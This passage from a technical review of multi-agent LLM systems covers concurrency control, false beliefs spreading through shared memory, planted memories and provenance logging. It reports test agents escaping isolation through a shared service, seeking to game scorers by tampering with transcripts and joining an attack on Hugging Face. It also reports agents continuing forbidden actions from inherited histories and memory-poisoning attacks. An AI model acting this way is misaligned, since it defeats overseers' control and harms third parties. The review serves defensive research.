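3. When the other agent's harness asks for $200, the database refuses, and that agent never places its order.
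4. If the shop rejects the first order, the harness returns the $200. After a timeout, the money stays reserved.

The agents can then take any amount of time to reason, because enforcing the limit no longer depends on what they read earlier. The reservation has to come before the purchase, because a version check on the balance file after both agents have ordered would detect the overspending but not prevent it.

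### Separate copies with a merge

Software developers usually solve this problem by giving each person a separate copy of the code and merging the changes later. Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, built a system called CAID that does the same for coding agents, using the version-control program Git:

1. A manager agent prepares a main copy of the code and works out which parts depend on others.
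2. It gives each engineer agent a separate copy and a task whose dependencies are already in the main copy.
3. The engineer writes the code, runs the relevant tests and submits the result.
4. The manager merges the result into the main copy. If two changes conflict, the engineer who submitted the conflicting change fetches the latest main copy, resolves the conflict and submits again.
5. The manager updates its list of dependencies and assigns the next task.

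Geng and Neubig compared CAID with a single agent and with a team that shared one workspace. In the shared workspace, a manager assigned the agents separate files and warned them not to interfere with each other. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025.

| Test | One agent | Team in a shared workspace | Team with separate copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench: reproducing research papers | 57.2% | 55.5% | 63.3% |
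| Commit0-Lite: writing Python libraries | 53.1% | 56.1% | 59.1% |

On PaperBench, multiple agents did slightly worse than one agent when they shared a workspace, but better than one agent when they worked in separate copies. On Commit0-Lite, multiple agents did better than one even in a shared workspace. Geng and Neubig attribute the difference to the tasks. The libraries in Commit0-Lite come with files and tests that show how to divide the work, while on PaperBench the manager has to work out how to divide a research paper.

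CAID's advantage over the single agent was tested statistically, but its advantage over the shared workspace (63.3% against 55.5%) was not, so chance may explain part of that gap. CAID also scored below the single agent on seven of the 20 papers. It cost about twice as much as one agent on PaperBench and four times as much on Commit0-Lite, and took longer on both. The engineers worked in parallel, but the manager still had to merge their work one piece at a time.

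Working in separate copies postpones conflicts until the merge, and a poor division of work can make the merge very hard. On one library, code from a team of four engineers passed 92.1% of the tests, while code from a team of eight passed 44.3%. In the team of eight, the manager had assigned several engineers to different functions in the same file.

Git compares only the text, so if one agent renames a function and another adds a call to the old name in a different file, Git will merge both changes without reporting a conflict, and the program will fail. The team needs to test the merged code as well as each separate copy. More checking takes time. In trials on eight of the libraries, having the manager review the code in every round raised the pass rate from 55.1% to 60.2%, but lengthened the average run from 2,244 to 3,689 seconds.

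Many things can't practically be copied for an agent to work on separately. An agent can't repair a copy of a running server cluster and merge the repair back, or spend money from a copy of a bank account.

### Putting dependent work in order

The system can delay a task that needs the result of another. For example, CAID's manager holds back a task until its dependencies are in the main copy.

*OSDAG* (2026) tested a scheduling system for teams of robots that tracks which steps depend on which. When the researchers removed this dependency information, every task failed because robots tried to move the same object at once or did steps in the wrong order. The team also finished one job faster when a robot could take on any task that was ready (26.0 seconds) than when each robot followed a fixed list and waited at every blocked step (41.6 seconds).

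This method is only as good as the list of dependencies. In two CAID runs on the same library, the code passed 34.3% of its tests when the manager assigned a file that much of the library depended on, and 8.7% when the manager never assigned it.

### Telling agents what has changed

Locks and version checks treat every change as a problem, because an ordinary program can't tell whether a change matters to its work. A language model often can. CoAgent, the system that Lyu and colleagues built, uses this ability:

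1. Before the agents start, CoAgent puts them in a fixed order. The final result has to match what they would have produced by taking turns in that order.
2. The agents then work at the same time. Every tool declares what it reads and what it changes, so CoAgent can keep track.
3. When an agent reads something, it sees changes by agents earlier in the order but not by those later in the order.
4. Changes take effect immediately, since a live system has no private copy. Each tool prepares a way to undo its change first. If a change by an earlier agent arrives late, CoAgent can undo the later agents' changes, apply the late one and then reapply the others.
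5. If an earlier agent changes something that a later agent has already read, CoAgent notifies the later agent. Its model decides whether the change matters and repairs only the affected work.
6. Actions that nobody can undo, such as payments and emails, wait until every earlier agent has finished.

In CoAgent, notifications go only from earlier agents to later ones, because otherwise the agents might never stop. Suppose x and y both start at 8, and one agent has to set x to half of y while another has to set y to half of x. If each responds to the other's changes, they will keep halving the numbers forever. With one-way notifications, the earlier agent sets x to 4 and stops. The later agent may first set y to 4, but after the notification it changes y to 2 and stops too.

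In the canary case, CoAgent notified the canary agent that geo had a new version. The agent corrected the canary's version 6.4 seconds after the repair and kept the rest of its work. The run took 32.8 seconds, compared with 31.8 seconds for the uncoordinated run that left the canary broken.

Lyu and colleagues tested five methods on ten pairs of tasks, half in a simulated office and half on live servers. They designed each pair to make the two agents conflict, and ran it ten times per method with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The table compares four of the methods with having the agents take turns.

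| Method | Outcome | Speed | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | Correct in 13% of runs | About 1.5 times as fast | About the same |
| Locks | Much more often correct, with 0.81 deadlocks per run | 1.04 times as fast | Substantially more |
| Version check and restart | Much more often correct, with 0.95 restarts per run | 0.93 times as fast | 1.83 times as many |
| CoAgent | Within 5% of taking turns | 1.4 times as fast | 1.15 times as many |

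Every pair of tasks contained a conflict, so the 13% does not measure how often ordinary work goes wrong. Each test also had only two agents, so the overhead of notifying and undoing could differ in a larger team.

CoAgent's main weakness is that it depends on the model's judgement. In five of its 100 runs, an agent received a notification and wrongly decided that the change didn't matter. That error rate may be acceptable for a document that someone will review, but a spending limit should still have the database check.

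CoAgent also can't track ordinary shell commands, which can change almost anything without declaring it. Its working agents therefore have to use tools that declare their changes, and a separate agent with read-only access to the system builds new tools on request. For 71 server tasks, this agent built 25 tools. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 63 of the tasks with these tools and 45 with an ordinary shell. The tasks ran one at a time, so the improvement came from having suitable tools, not from preventing conflicts. This result suggests that requiring declared tools need not make agents less capable.

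### How many coordination failures are conflicts?

Yang and colleagues argue more broadly that many failures researchers blame on poor communication or coordination are concurrency failures, caused by uncontrolled access to shared state. They therefore say developers should build in explicit controls from the start. In the slides for *Position*, they answer three opposing views.

Yang and colleagues argue that better models will not solve the problem, because the chance of a conflict approaches certainty as the number of agents grows, however good the model is, and because nobody can audit coordination that exists only in a model's weights. Lyu and colleagues add that a stronger model would have made the same mistakes in the canary case, since each step was right when the agent took it. These arguments are mostly convincing, but the repair agent did see the canary in its final check, and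 a more careful model might have looked at the canary's version. Better models can catch more of these errors if something in their context shows the change.

Yang and colleagues reject the view that database methods are enough, arguing that agents' reasoning takes too long and costs too much for ordinary locks and restarts. Lyu and colleagues' results support this for tasks with frequent conflicts, where both methods removed nearly all the benefit of working in parallel. Both methods still prevented most of the errors, so they may be good enough when conflicts are rare. An ordinary database works well for a short step such as reserving money.

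Some data structures guarantee that all copies of the data will eventually agree. Yang and colleagues reject the view that this is enough, because the copies can agree on a result that breaks the rules. After the two purchases, every copy of the balance could correctly show that the agents had spent $400 of the user's $300.

These replies show that conflicts need their own controls, but not that conflicts explain most of the failures other researchers have observed. Yang and colleagues argue for the latter claim by reclassifying failures from earlier studies, and much of the reclassification is doubtful.

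Yang and colleagues take their largest figure from *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the position paper. *Silo-Bench* divides the data for a calculation among up to 100 agents, which must combine it to find the answer. Yang and colleagues attribute 67.1% of the failures to concurrency. They appear to have added together the 37.2% in which agents answered too early, which they attribute to missing synchronisation, and the 29.9% in which agents gave different answers, which they attribute to conflicting states.

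Adding these percentages is wrong because they are shares of all 301 runs, including the successful ones, and 67 runs had both problems. At least one of the two problems occurred in 135 runs. Since 148 runs failed, up to 91% of failures could have involved at least one of them.

The more serious difficulty is that the errors did not come from conflicting changes, because nobody changed the original data. The agents worked in synchronised rounds, and messages sent in one round arrived at the start of the next. One agent answered after contacting only 28 of the 100 agents, so its information was incomplete rather than outdated. In another run, 100 agents gave 12 different answers for the same checksum. Liu and colleagues concluded that the agents communicated reasonably well but often failed to judge whether they had enough information or to combine it correctly.

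A rule that blocks an answer until all the data has arrived would help, and could be called a form of concurrency control. But locks, version checks and separate copies would do little for an agent that has all the right numbers and adds them incorrectly. Yang and colleagues themselves write that systems whose agents have separate inputs face less risk from concurrency, and Silo-Bench is such a system.

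In one Silo-Bench arrangement, agents communicated through shared files, and updates could be lost because a later write replaced an earlier one. DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded in 31.5% of these runs, compared with 38.9% and 40.4% for two kinds of messaging. Overwritten files may explain some of that difference. The other two models did better with shared files than with one kind of messaging and worse than with the other, so lost updates can't be the main reason the agents failed.

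Yang and colleagues also attribute "inter-agent misalignment" to stale reads and inconsistent state. This category accounts for 36.9% of failures in MAST, a 2025 study of multi-agent systems. *LumiMAS* (2025) lists problems from the category, such as restarting a conversation, withholding information and ignoring another agent's input. None of these is by definition a stale read. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), the systems in MAST shared a workspace, so stale reads were possible if agents worked at the same time. Determining whether one occurred would require knowing the timing of each failure.

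In some of the other systems that Yang and colleagues cite, the agents took turns. They report that a bug-fixing system solved 22% of its problems with a graph of dependent tasks and 10% without it. But *CodeR* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes each agent in that system as finishing its task before activating the next, so the graph may well have helped, but not by preventing simultaneous changes. Yang and colleagues also set their stale-read example in systems such as MetaGPT, which Lyu and colleagues list among those that run one agent at a time.

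CAID is better evidence for the position paper, because its agents worked at the same time and did better with separate copies than in a shared workspace. The robot experiment and the canary case also support it. Together, the three show that conflicts can ruin a task, but all come from tests that researchers set up. Lyu and colleagues report that Cursor, a commercial coding tool, gives parallel agents separate copies of the code, much as Claude Code separates their files. These precautions suggest that vendors expect conflicts, but they don't show how often developers run into them.

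Before adding locks or separate copies to a failing system, a developer should check the timestamps. A conflict requires that one agent changed something another agent had read and was still relying on. If that didn't happen, the cause is more likely to be a bad handoff, missing information or faulty reasoning, which controlling access to the files won't fix.

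## When a false belief spreads through many agents

Locks and version checks stop agents from overwriting each other's work, but they don't help when one agent saves a false statement and the others read it exactly as written.

Suppose an agent reads an email announcing that another department no longer has a purchase limit. It misunderstands and saves a note to the shared memory: "The $300 limit no longer applies." A second agent reads the note and repeats it in a report. A third agent finds the note and the report and concludes that two sources agree, although both come from the same misread email. The note and the report remain after the first agent's session ends, so later agents can find them.

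An investigator should examine how a false claim spreads separately from how it persists. It spreads through agents that read each other's output, and it persists wherever it is stored. Disconnecting the first agent stops that agent from misleading anyone else directly, but its note remains. Deleting the note still leaves the claim in the report and in any copies in other agents' private memories.

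### Counting new carriers

As a rough guide, a false note is likely to spread if each agent that adopts it passes it on to more than one new agent on average. Suppose five agents read the note, and each adopts it with probability 0.3. This produces an average of 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 new carriers. If each carrier writes a note that five more agents read, the expected number of new carriers grows to 2.25, then 3.4, then 5.1. With three readers per note, the expected numbers are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73, and the error tends to die out after reaching an average of ten agents, including the first.

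These are averages, so chance matters a lot at the start. Even with five readers, there is a 17% probability that none of the first five adopts the note, and a 32% probability that the error dies out at some point.

Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, use a version of this calculation from the study of epidemics:

$$R_0 = \frac{\lambda}{\gamma}\, q$$

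Here $\lambda$ is the rate at which a carrier reaches other agents, $\gamma$ is the rate at which carriers recover or are isolated, and $q$ is the probability that a reader adopts the claim. An error can keep spreading when $R_0$ is above 1. If a carrier reaches five agents a day, stays active for one day, and $q$ is 0.3, then $R_0$ is 1.5. Correcting carriers within half a day reduces it to 0.75, even if the agents are just as easy to mislead.

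The count leaves out several things. A team eventually runs out of new readers. A supervisor may reach everyone, while a worker reaches only the supervisor. A stored note can keep gaining readers after the agent that wrote it has stopped. Agents that run on the same model may also misread the same email independently, which looks like spread even though no agent has influenced another.

The count also assumes that an agent is no more likely to adopt a claim on its fifth encounter than on its first. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) tested the effect of repetition in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*. They told a small language model how many of its ten peers had accepted a claim about the next day's temperature in Boston, then measured how likely it was to adopt the claim. The probability followed an S-shaped curve, rising steeply once enough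 peers had accepted the claim. For one plausible claim, the probability reached 50% after three endorsements from experts, but only after about nine from unreliable peers.

They then connected 30 simulated agents. In conditions where a claim could either catch on or fail, 67% of the agents ended up believing it in tightly clustered networks and 43% in randomly connected ones, although the average number of connections per agent was the same. In a cluster, the agents that read an agent that believes the claim also read each other, so each soon hears the claim from several others. It counts these as separate endorsements even if they all come from one source.

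### How an error takes over a team

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models the spread of a false claim one round at a time. It defines an agent as having adopted the claim if the agent's output states the claim or depends on it. An agent that skips the budget check because of the false note has adopted its claim, even if the agent never repeats it.

The model gives each agent $i$ a probability $s_i(t)$ of having adopted the claim at round $t$. The average of these probabilities over all $n$ agents is the share of the system affected:

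$$S(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i(t)$$

The team has reached a *false consensus* when $S(t)$ stays above a chosen threshold for a set number of rounds. The minimum duration excludes mistakes that the agents soon correct.

Each agent's probability changes as follows:

$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \bigl(1-s_i(t)\bigr)\Bigl[1-\prod_{j \in \mathcal{N}(i)}\bigl(1-\beta s_j(t)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The first term covers agents that already hold the claim, each of which drops it with probability $\delta$ per round. The second covers agents that don't hold it. The product runs over every agent $j$ whose output agent $i$ reads, and $\beta$ is the probability that one carrier persuades one reader in a round. If an agent reads output from three carriers and $\beta$ is 0.3, its chance of adopting the claim in that round is $1 - 0.7^3$, or about 66%.

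When few agents hold the claim, it tends to spread if

$$\beta\,\rho(A) > \delta$$

where $\rho(A)$, the spectral radius of the table of connections, measures how strongly the network can amplify an error. If every agent reads exactly three others, $\rho(A)$ is 3. With $\beta = 0.3$, the left side is 0.9, the figure at which the simple count predicted that the error would die out. But the simple count gives each carrier only one chance to persuade its readers. In this model, a carrier keeps trying until it drops the claim. If $\delta$ is 0.2, a carrier lasts five rounds on average and can persuade about 4.5 others before readers start to run out.

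The condition can also miss a serious failure. In a one-way pipeline, no output returns to an earlier agent, so $\rho(A)$ is zero and the condition never predicts growth, but an error can still pass from the first agent to the last. Xie and colleagues describe the condition as a heuristic for early analysis and say it does not predict the risk in a deployed system.

The model's curves matched the observed spread closely, but Xie and colleagues fitted $\beta$ and $\delta$ separately for each type of network. The match therefore doesn't show that the model could predict what a new team would do. The fitted values of $\delta$, between 0 and 0.025, do show that agents hardly ever dropped the claim without help.

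### What happened in six agent frameworks

Xie and colleagues tested teams of agents built with six popular frameworks. They put a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source in the first agent's instructions. In five of the six frameworks, every agent eventually adopted it. Some of these teams included a reviewer or quality checker, but these did not reliably stop the error.

Agents are meant to trust their developer's instructions, so this test may exaggerate how easily an ordinary mistake spreads. In another test, the false claim arrived in a message. A plain statement of the claim rarely affected the final result, although it did in 46.7% of runs in one setting. When the message presented the claim as company policy, it affected 85–100% of final results in five frameworks and 32–52% in the sixth, CrewAI.

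In two frameworks where a supervisor coordinates workers, an error that began with the supervisor infected the whole team. When the error began with a worker, the average infection rates were 9.7% and 15.9%, because it could spread only if the supervisor adopted it. A developer who can check only one agent's messages should probably check the supervisor's.

Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to correct with time. Agents had worked from the false claim for an average of 1.0 rounds before a correction at step 2, and 3.9 rounds before a correction at step 6. A later correction does leave more work to redo. But the number of rounds would rise with any delay, even if the agents accepted the correction immediately, so the increase is not evidence that they resist correction.

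To contain errors, Xie and colleagues added a program that intercepts every message between agents:

1. It splits the message into separate claims and compares each with the claims it has already confirmed.
2. If a claim contradicts a confirmed one, it returns the message to the sender with the evidence and asks for a rewrite.
3. If it can neither support nor contradict a claim, it either labels the claim uncertain or checks it against outside evidence, depending on the mode.
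4. It records where each claim came from and how it relates to the others.

The table compares three modes of this program with two other defences, averaged over three frameworks and three kinds of false message.

| Defence | Final results without the error | Usable results without the error | Tokens per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent reviews its own message | 32% | 32% | 12,700 |
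| Label uncertain claims | 89% | 88% | 21,200 |
| Check uncertain claims from influential agents | 93% | 91% | 30,800 |
| Check all uncertain claims | 94% | 93% | 57,600 |
| AGrail, which checks whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,900 |

AGrail kept the error out of most final results but usually left the team with nothing usable. Judging a defence only by whether the error disappeared would miss this. Some results were also weaker than the averages suggest. With the LangGraph framework, for example, the labelling mode kept the false "company policy" out of only 58% of final results.

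Detecting the error barely helped unless the program also blocked it. When Xie and colleagues kept the checks but removed the blocking, only 3.1% of results were free of the error, compared with 2.2% with no defence. The program checked uncertain claims against a knowledge base the researchers had built. For the false note about the purchase limit, the equivalent of that knowledge base would be the finance department's record.

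### Agents that continue what they wouldn't start

Wu and colleagues study unsafe plans rather than false beliefs, but both can spread through text that one agent leaves for another. They propose an epidemic account with three stages: one agent goes wrong by itself, others follow it, and some of them recover. Their main evidence concerns the second stage.

In one experiment, four models attempted 20 tasks, each with a forbidden action. The models took that action in 0–5% of runs on normal versions of the tasks, and in 10–90% when a user asked for it directly. In a third version, the model received a history in which an agent was about to take the action, followed by the message "Continue", and it took the action in 40–95% of runs. Testing agents only on normal tasks would therefore reveal little about how they react to another agent's bad plan.

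The experiment covers one step and uses artificial histories, so it does not demonstrate an outbreak. It also can't establish how often agents go wrong by themselves. Even a model with no violations in 20 tasks could have a true rate of up to about 14%.

Counting only violations can make a stuck agent look as if it has recovered. When Wu and colleagues truncated the histories, DeepSeek-V4-Flash never took the forbidden action in 60 runs, but it never completed a task safely either. It timed out in 22 runs, and the other 38 ended unresolved.

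A group can also reach a false belief from accurate but incomplete evidence. In *Flag Game* (Pavlova and Tanaka, 2026), each agent sees a small piece of a hidden flag, and the agents exchange guesses about the country. When GPT-4o agents talked in pairs, accuracy was highest in groups of 16. Smaller groups more often agreed on a wrong country, while larger ones more often split between the right country and a plausible rival. The game shows that adding agents doesn't necessarily average out their mistakes, though Pavlova and Tanaka warn against using it to draw conclusions about deployed systems.

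### After the source has stopped

In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested both the spread and the persistence of false beliefs. They invented 540 false claims, for example, that a pop group had added a nonexistent member. In each trial, one agent promoted a claim to five honest agents over ten rounds. Every agent had a private memory, exchanged messages with its neighbours, and could search a small simulated web. The promoter published an article each round, and honest agents that accepted the claim published supporting articles too.

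When asked about the claims directly, the ten models accepted between 0% and 9.1% of them. After ten rounds, acceptance ranged from 34% to 96%, depending on the model and the network. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 35%, GPT-5.5 averaged 50%, and Qwen3-32B averaged 94.5%. Qwen models accepted 82% of the logically or physically impossible claims.

The false belief spread mainly through the shared web. With Qwen3-8B, acceptance was 85.0% when agents could only search the web, 27.5% when they could only talk to each other, and 84.4% when they had the web, conversation and memory. For most models, changing who could talk to whom made little difference to the final result, perhaps because every agent could still find the same articles. A developer who restricts messages between agents but gives them all the same store may gain little protection.

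Memory alone produced only 6.6% acceptance, but an agent with no messages or search results has no outside claims to remember, so the low rate doesn't mean that private memory is harmless.

In another set of trials, the promoter stopped at round 5, but its articles stayed on the web and the honest agents kept their memories. Five rounds later, acceptance had changed by less than one percentage point at every level of plausibility, in both models tested. Removing the agent that started an error is therefore not enough to undo its spread.

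Banerjee and Moghaddas found a similar effect. They gradually increased the share of simulated agents that would never give up the claim, until the whole group believed it. When they then reduced that share to zero, the group still believed the claim. They conclude that a consensus is far harder to remove than to establish, but they never gave the agents evidence against the claim.

Yu and colleagues tested corrections. Without any, acceptance of the false claim with Qwen3-8B was 84.4%. Adding articles that refuted the claim reduced acceptance to 57.1%, and sending a correction to every agent reduced it to 27.8%. Two preventive measures had much less effect. Reminding agents from the start to think independently left acceptance at 79.7%, and labelling the original web pages as official left it at 83.4%.

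This result doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that prevention is easier than correction, because the corrections identified the false claim while the preventive measures were general. Someone also has to discover that a claim is false before correcting it, and agents may act on it in the meantime. Even the best correction left more than a quarter of the agents believing the claim.

A stored summary can also pass on an influence that a filter would not detect. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated online discussions in which one agent was either hostile or constructive and later agents read a running summary. Across 200 pairs of discussions, every summary passed the toxicity filter. Even so, later replies averaged 0.141 on a toxicity scale from 0 to 1 after a hostile start and 0.001 after a constructive one. In that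 comparison, the later agents also saw the message they were answering. When they saw only the summary, the gap was still 0.097.

Rewriting the finished summary reduced the gap from 0.140 to 0.086, while cleaning each message before summarizing it reduced the gap to less than 0.001. Hostility is different from a false fact, but the result suggests checking the original messages as well as the summary, because a summary may keep a message's effect without the words that would reveal it.

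Simulated groups differ from deployed systems in ways that could make the problem look either worse or better than it is. Yu and colleagues tested claims about things that do not exist, so no page on the simulated web contradicted them directly, but a deployed purchasing agent could look up the real limit. Banerjee and Moghaddas tested small models that answered in one word and had only their peers' opinions to go on. On the other hand, these groups had 6 to 30 agents and were created for a single experiment, whereas a company's shared memory may serve hundreds of agents for months.

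### An unplanned message board

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated. But the agents all installed software through the same service, and some noticed that they could see traces of each other's activity there. They began using the service as a message board.

The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two staff members of the AI evaluation organisation and a researcher from Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

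Many agents had impossible tasks and looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. They concluded from the published paper about the test that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any solution that did not use the intended method. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up this check.

About ten hours after the board began, the agent that had started it gave a newcomer a file of its research and told it that the scorer was strict in this way. The newcomer became one of the main coordinators. While active, it sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board. More than 15% of those it sent concerned ways to tamper with transcripts, which agents wanted to do because they believed in a check that did not exist.

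Pavlova and Tanaka interpret the incident as a false belief that a few agents formed from partial evidence and that then spread through the board. The newcomer's case supports this, but some agents probably reached the conclusion by themselves, because their instructions also included a warning that they would fail if they used another method, and they could read the same paper. To show that a belief spread, an investigator has to find out what each agent had read before it first acted on the belief.

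The board could also preserve a belief that an agent had lost. Resetting an agent's working environment returned its memory to an earlier state, but, as METR point out, the agent's messages stayed on the board. The agent could then read its own earlier conclusion and mistake it for another agent's.

Wu and colleagues found that other test systems may also connect agents by accident. With one coding agent's default settings, two supposedly separate environments could exchange data over a shared network. They recommend checking for such connections by writing a new, unique marker in one run and trying to read it from another. Developers should repeat this check with runs at different times, since a shared file or account can connect agents that never run simultaneously.

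### One user's facts in another user's answers

A shared store can also spread a statement that was true when an agent saved it. Suppose one assistant serves a whole company. A marketing manager tells it that her monthly limit is $500, and it saves "the purchase limit is $500". An engineer with a $300 limit later asks how much he can spend, and the assistant tells him $500.

The assistant saved the number without recording whose limit it was. Nobody had attacked the system or given it false information. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines this kind of contamination between users of a shared agent.

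Deleting the entry would fix the engineer's answer but could make the manager's wrong. Each entry should record who supplied it and which people or projects it applies to, and the harness should use that information when it retrieves memories. To test a suspected case, an investigator can ask the question again with only the affected user's entries available. If the answer is then correct several times in a row, another user's entry is the likely cause.

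### Planted memories

An attacker can cause the same errors deliberately by getting an agent to save a false fact, a made-up preference or an invented rule. The attacker does not need direct access to the memory store. Yu and colleagues cite one study in which attackers planted entries using only ordinary queries, and another in which agents imitated false records of past successes. When agents share a store, one planted entry can mislead all of them.

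*AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a set of security tests for agents, covers planted memories both as a result of an attack and as a starting point for one. The first kind of test checks whether an agent saves something harmful after reading untrustworthy material. The second gives the agent an ordinary task when its memory already contains a false entry. A developer needs both, because an agent that is careful about what it saves may still trust everything it finds in its memory.

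Li and colleagues also give the agent separate scores for avoiding harm, recognising the attack and completing the user's task. An agent can avoid harm by luck, for example because it never needed the false entry. The entry is still in the store, though, and the next task may depend on it.

Some planted entries will probably get past any filter, so they should not be able to grant permission. Wu and colleagues similarly argue that inherited histories can supply facts and plans but should not count as authorisation. A harness that enforces the purchase limit outside the prompt should therefore read the current limit from a finance record that no agent can edit.

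## Recording enough to reproduce the failure

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code complained that the coding agent had become forgetful, repeating itself and choosing odd tools. The model had not changed, but according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the harness was causing it to lose its earlier reasoning.

Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation, so that on later turns the model can see why it made an edit or called a tool. On 26 March, Anthropic made a change that was meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session that had been idle for more than an hour. By then the server's cached copy of the conversation has expired and the server has to process everything again, so leaving out old reasoning saves money. Because of a bug, the harness cleared the reasoning on every turn for the rest of the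 session, and the model could see only its most recent block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, the model lost even the reasoning behind that step.

The repeated clearing also kept the server from reusing its cache. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints that usage limits were running out too fast.

The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. The fault appeared only after an idle hour, so an ordinary short test would not trigger it. Two unrelated changes then hid it from the engineers looking for it. One was an experiment with message queues that ran only inside Anthropic. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version.

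The complaints were also hard to trace to a single cause because Anthropic had made other changes. It lowered the default amount of reasoning in March and added an instruction to write less in April. Each change affected different users at different times. Engineers needed over a week to find and confirm the cause of the forgetfulness, and they fixed it on 10 April.

OpenAI had investigated similar complaints about its coding agent, Codex, in October 2025. Tibo (2025) reports in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that the team found no single large fault. Part of the problem was again in the harness, because more sessions were using compaction and performance fell with each compaction in a session. OpenAI helped the investigation by moving all its staff to the same setup as its customers and adding a feedback command that let engineers trace a complaint to the exact conversation and the hardware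 that had processed it.

An investigator could have found the Claude Code fault by counting the reasoning blocks available to the model on each turn. The count should grow during a session, but here it stayed at one. A log of the messages alone might not have revealed this, because the harness attached an instruction to each request telling the API to discard the older reasoning. The log could therefore have included text that the model never received.

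### What ordinary logs leave out

Stella Laurenzo, an outside analyst, examined 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that the agent was doing less research before editing, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*. The files were good evidence that the agent's behaviour had changed, but separating the three causes required access to the harness.

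Most logging tools record each call to a model or a tool. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* and found that these logging tools are less consistent in recording messages between agents and the permissions behind an action. If a log contains every prompt in full, an investigator can compare two prompts to work out what compaction removed. But full prompts don't show which entries a memory store merged, or whether a rollback also reset the server's cache.

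In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) tested what a log must contain for a model to diagnose a failure. They generated 216 runs in which an agent chose a reference to the wrong record early on, and later steps updated that record without any error. Five models read the logs. When the logs contained only fields from common logging standards, the models detected nearly every failure but identified the step where it began in at most 0.5% of cases. With complete logs, they identified that step in 34% to 97% of cases.

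The most important field was the reference the agent had chosen, and every model scored zero without it. Removing the list of what each reference stood for also lowered scores considerably. These were artificial runs with one general kind of fault, but the same problem would arise with the purchase limit. A log of the order shows the overspending, but the investigator also needs to know which limit the agent used and where the agent got it.

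### What to record at each transfer

Shah and Kathrotia propose that the harness write a record every time state moves between the four stores. Each record includes the source of the content, who wrote it and when, a hash of what went in and what came out, and the checks the harness ran. For shared files, it should also include the version the agent read.

Each record also contains a hash of the previous record, so altering or deleting one later breaks the chain of hashes. The harness has to write these records itself, because a model's account of what it read may be wrong.

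| Transfer | What to add to the record | Check that needs no model |
|---|---|---|
| Context assembly | Hashes of rule files, tool descriptions and recalled memories | Do the hashes match the expected files? |
| Observation | The tool call that produced the text | Did the harness issue that call? |
| Action | Exact arguments, the approval, and how often the agent has used it | Does the approval cover this action, and is it still unused? |
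| Compaction | Rules, names and numbers kept or dropped; location of the full transcript | Do the names and numbers appear in the summary? |
| Memory write | Source passages | Does the entry have an acceptable source? |
| Consolidation | Entries merged or retired | Does each new entry link to its sources? |
| Rollback | Saved versions of the files, conversation, memory and cache | Do they all belong to the same moment? |
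| Delegation | The task and permissions passed on, and the result | Does the subagent have only permissions that its parent has? |

The harness has to supply the source in each record, because a web page can contain the words "approved by finance". In one experiment Shah and Kathrotia cite, a single planted line defeated a simple source check in most of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. Matching each tool result to a call the harness had issued fixed this.

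Checks that don't use a model are fast, and arguments or instructions in hostile text don't change their results, but they can't assess meaning. Deciding whether a reworded rule is still binding takes a model, and text in the context may mislead that model too. The harness should therefore save the model's prompt and answer, and extract the user's rules before the agent reads any outside content.

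Suppose the harness compacts a conversation that includes the $300 purchase limit. The summary reads: "The user has spent $120 this month and wants to keep costs down." The record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Transfer | Second compaction in session 41 |
| Time | 3 March, 10:42:07 |
| Writer | Summarising model, which the harness called |
| Input | Messages 1–212, hash 7c1e |
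| Versions read | Order log, version 8, read at 10:15 |
| Output | Summary, hash b94a |
| Kept | "$120 spent", from the order log |
| Dropped | "The limit is now $300 a month", from the user's message 14 |
| Check without a model | "$300" appears in the summary: no |
| Check with a model | The limit is still binding: no (prompt and answer saved) |
| Full text | Location of the transcript before compaction |
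| Previous record | Hash 03df |

Later the agent orders a $240 monitor, which takes the month's total to $360. The record of the order lists summary b94a among its inputs. The investigator finds the compaction that produced b94a and sees that its input included the user's limit but the summary did not. With only the later prompt and the order, the investigator could not tell whether the user had ever set a limit.

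If the summary had contained "aim for about $300", the search for "$300" would have found a match, and only the model's check could have found the problem.

### Testing the records on injected faults

Shah and Kathrotia built a version of this system and tested it on 240 multi-step runs. Half the runs had no faults. The other 120 covered six kinds of fault, such as a rule lost in compaction or an approval the agent reused after a rollback, with 20 runs of each kind. They compared their records with a log of tool calls and with a log in the format of OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for recording what software does.

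| What the harness recorded | Faults detected | False alarms in clean runs | Correct step identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry log | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, checks without a model | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
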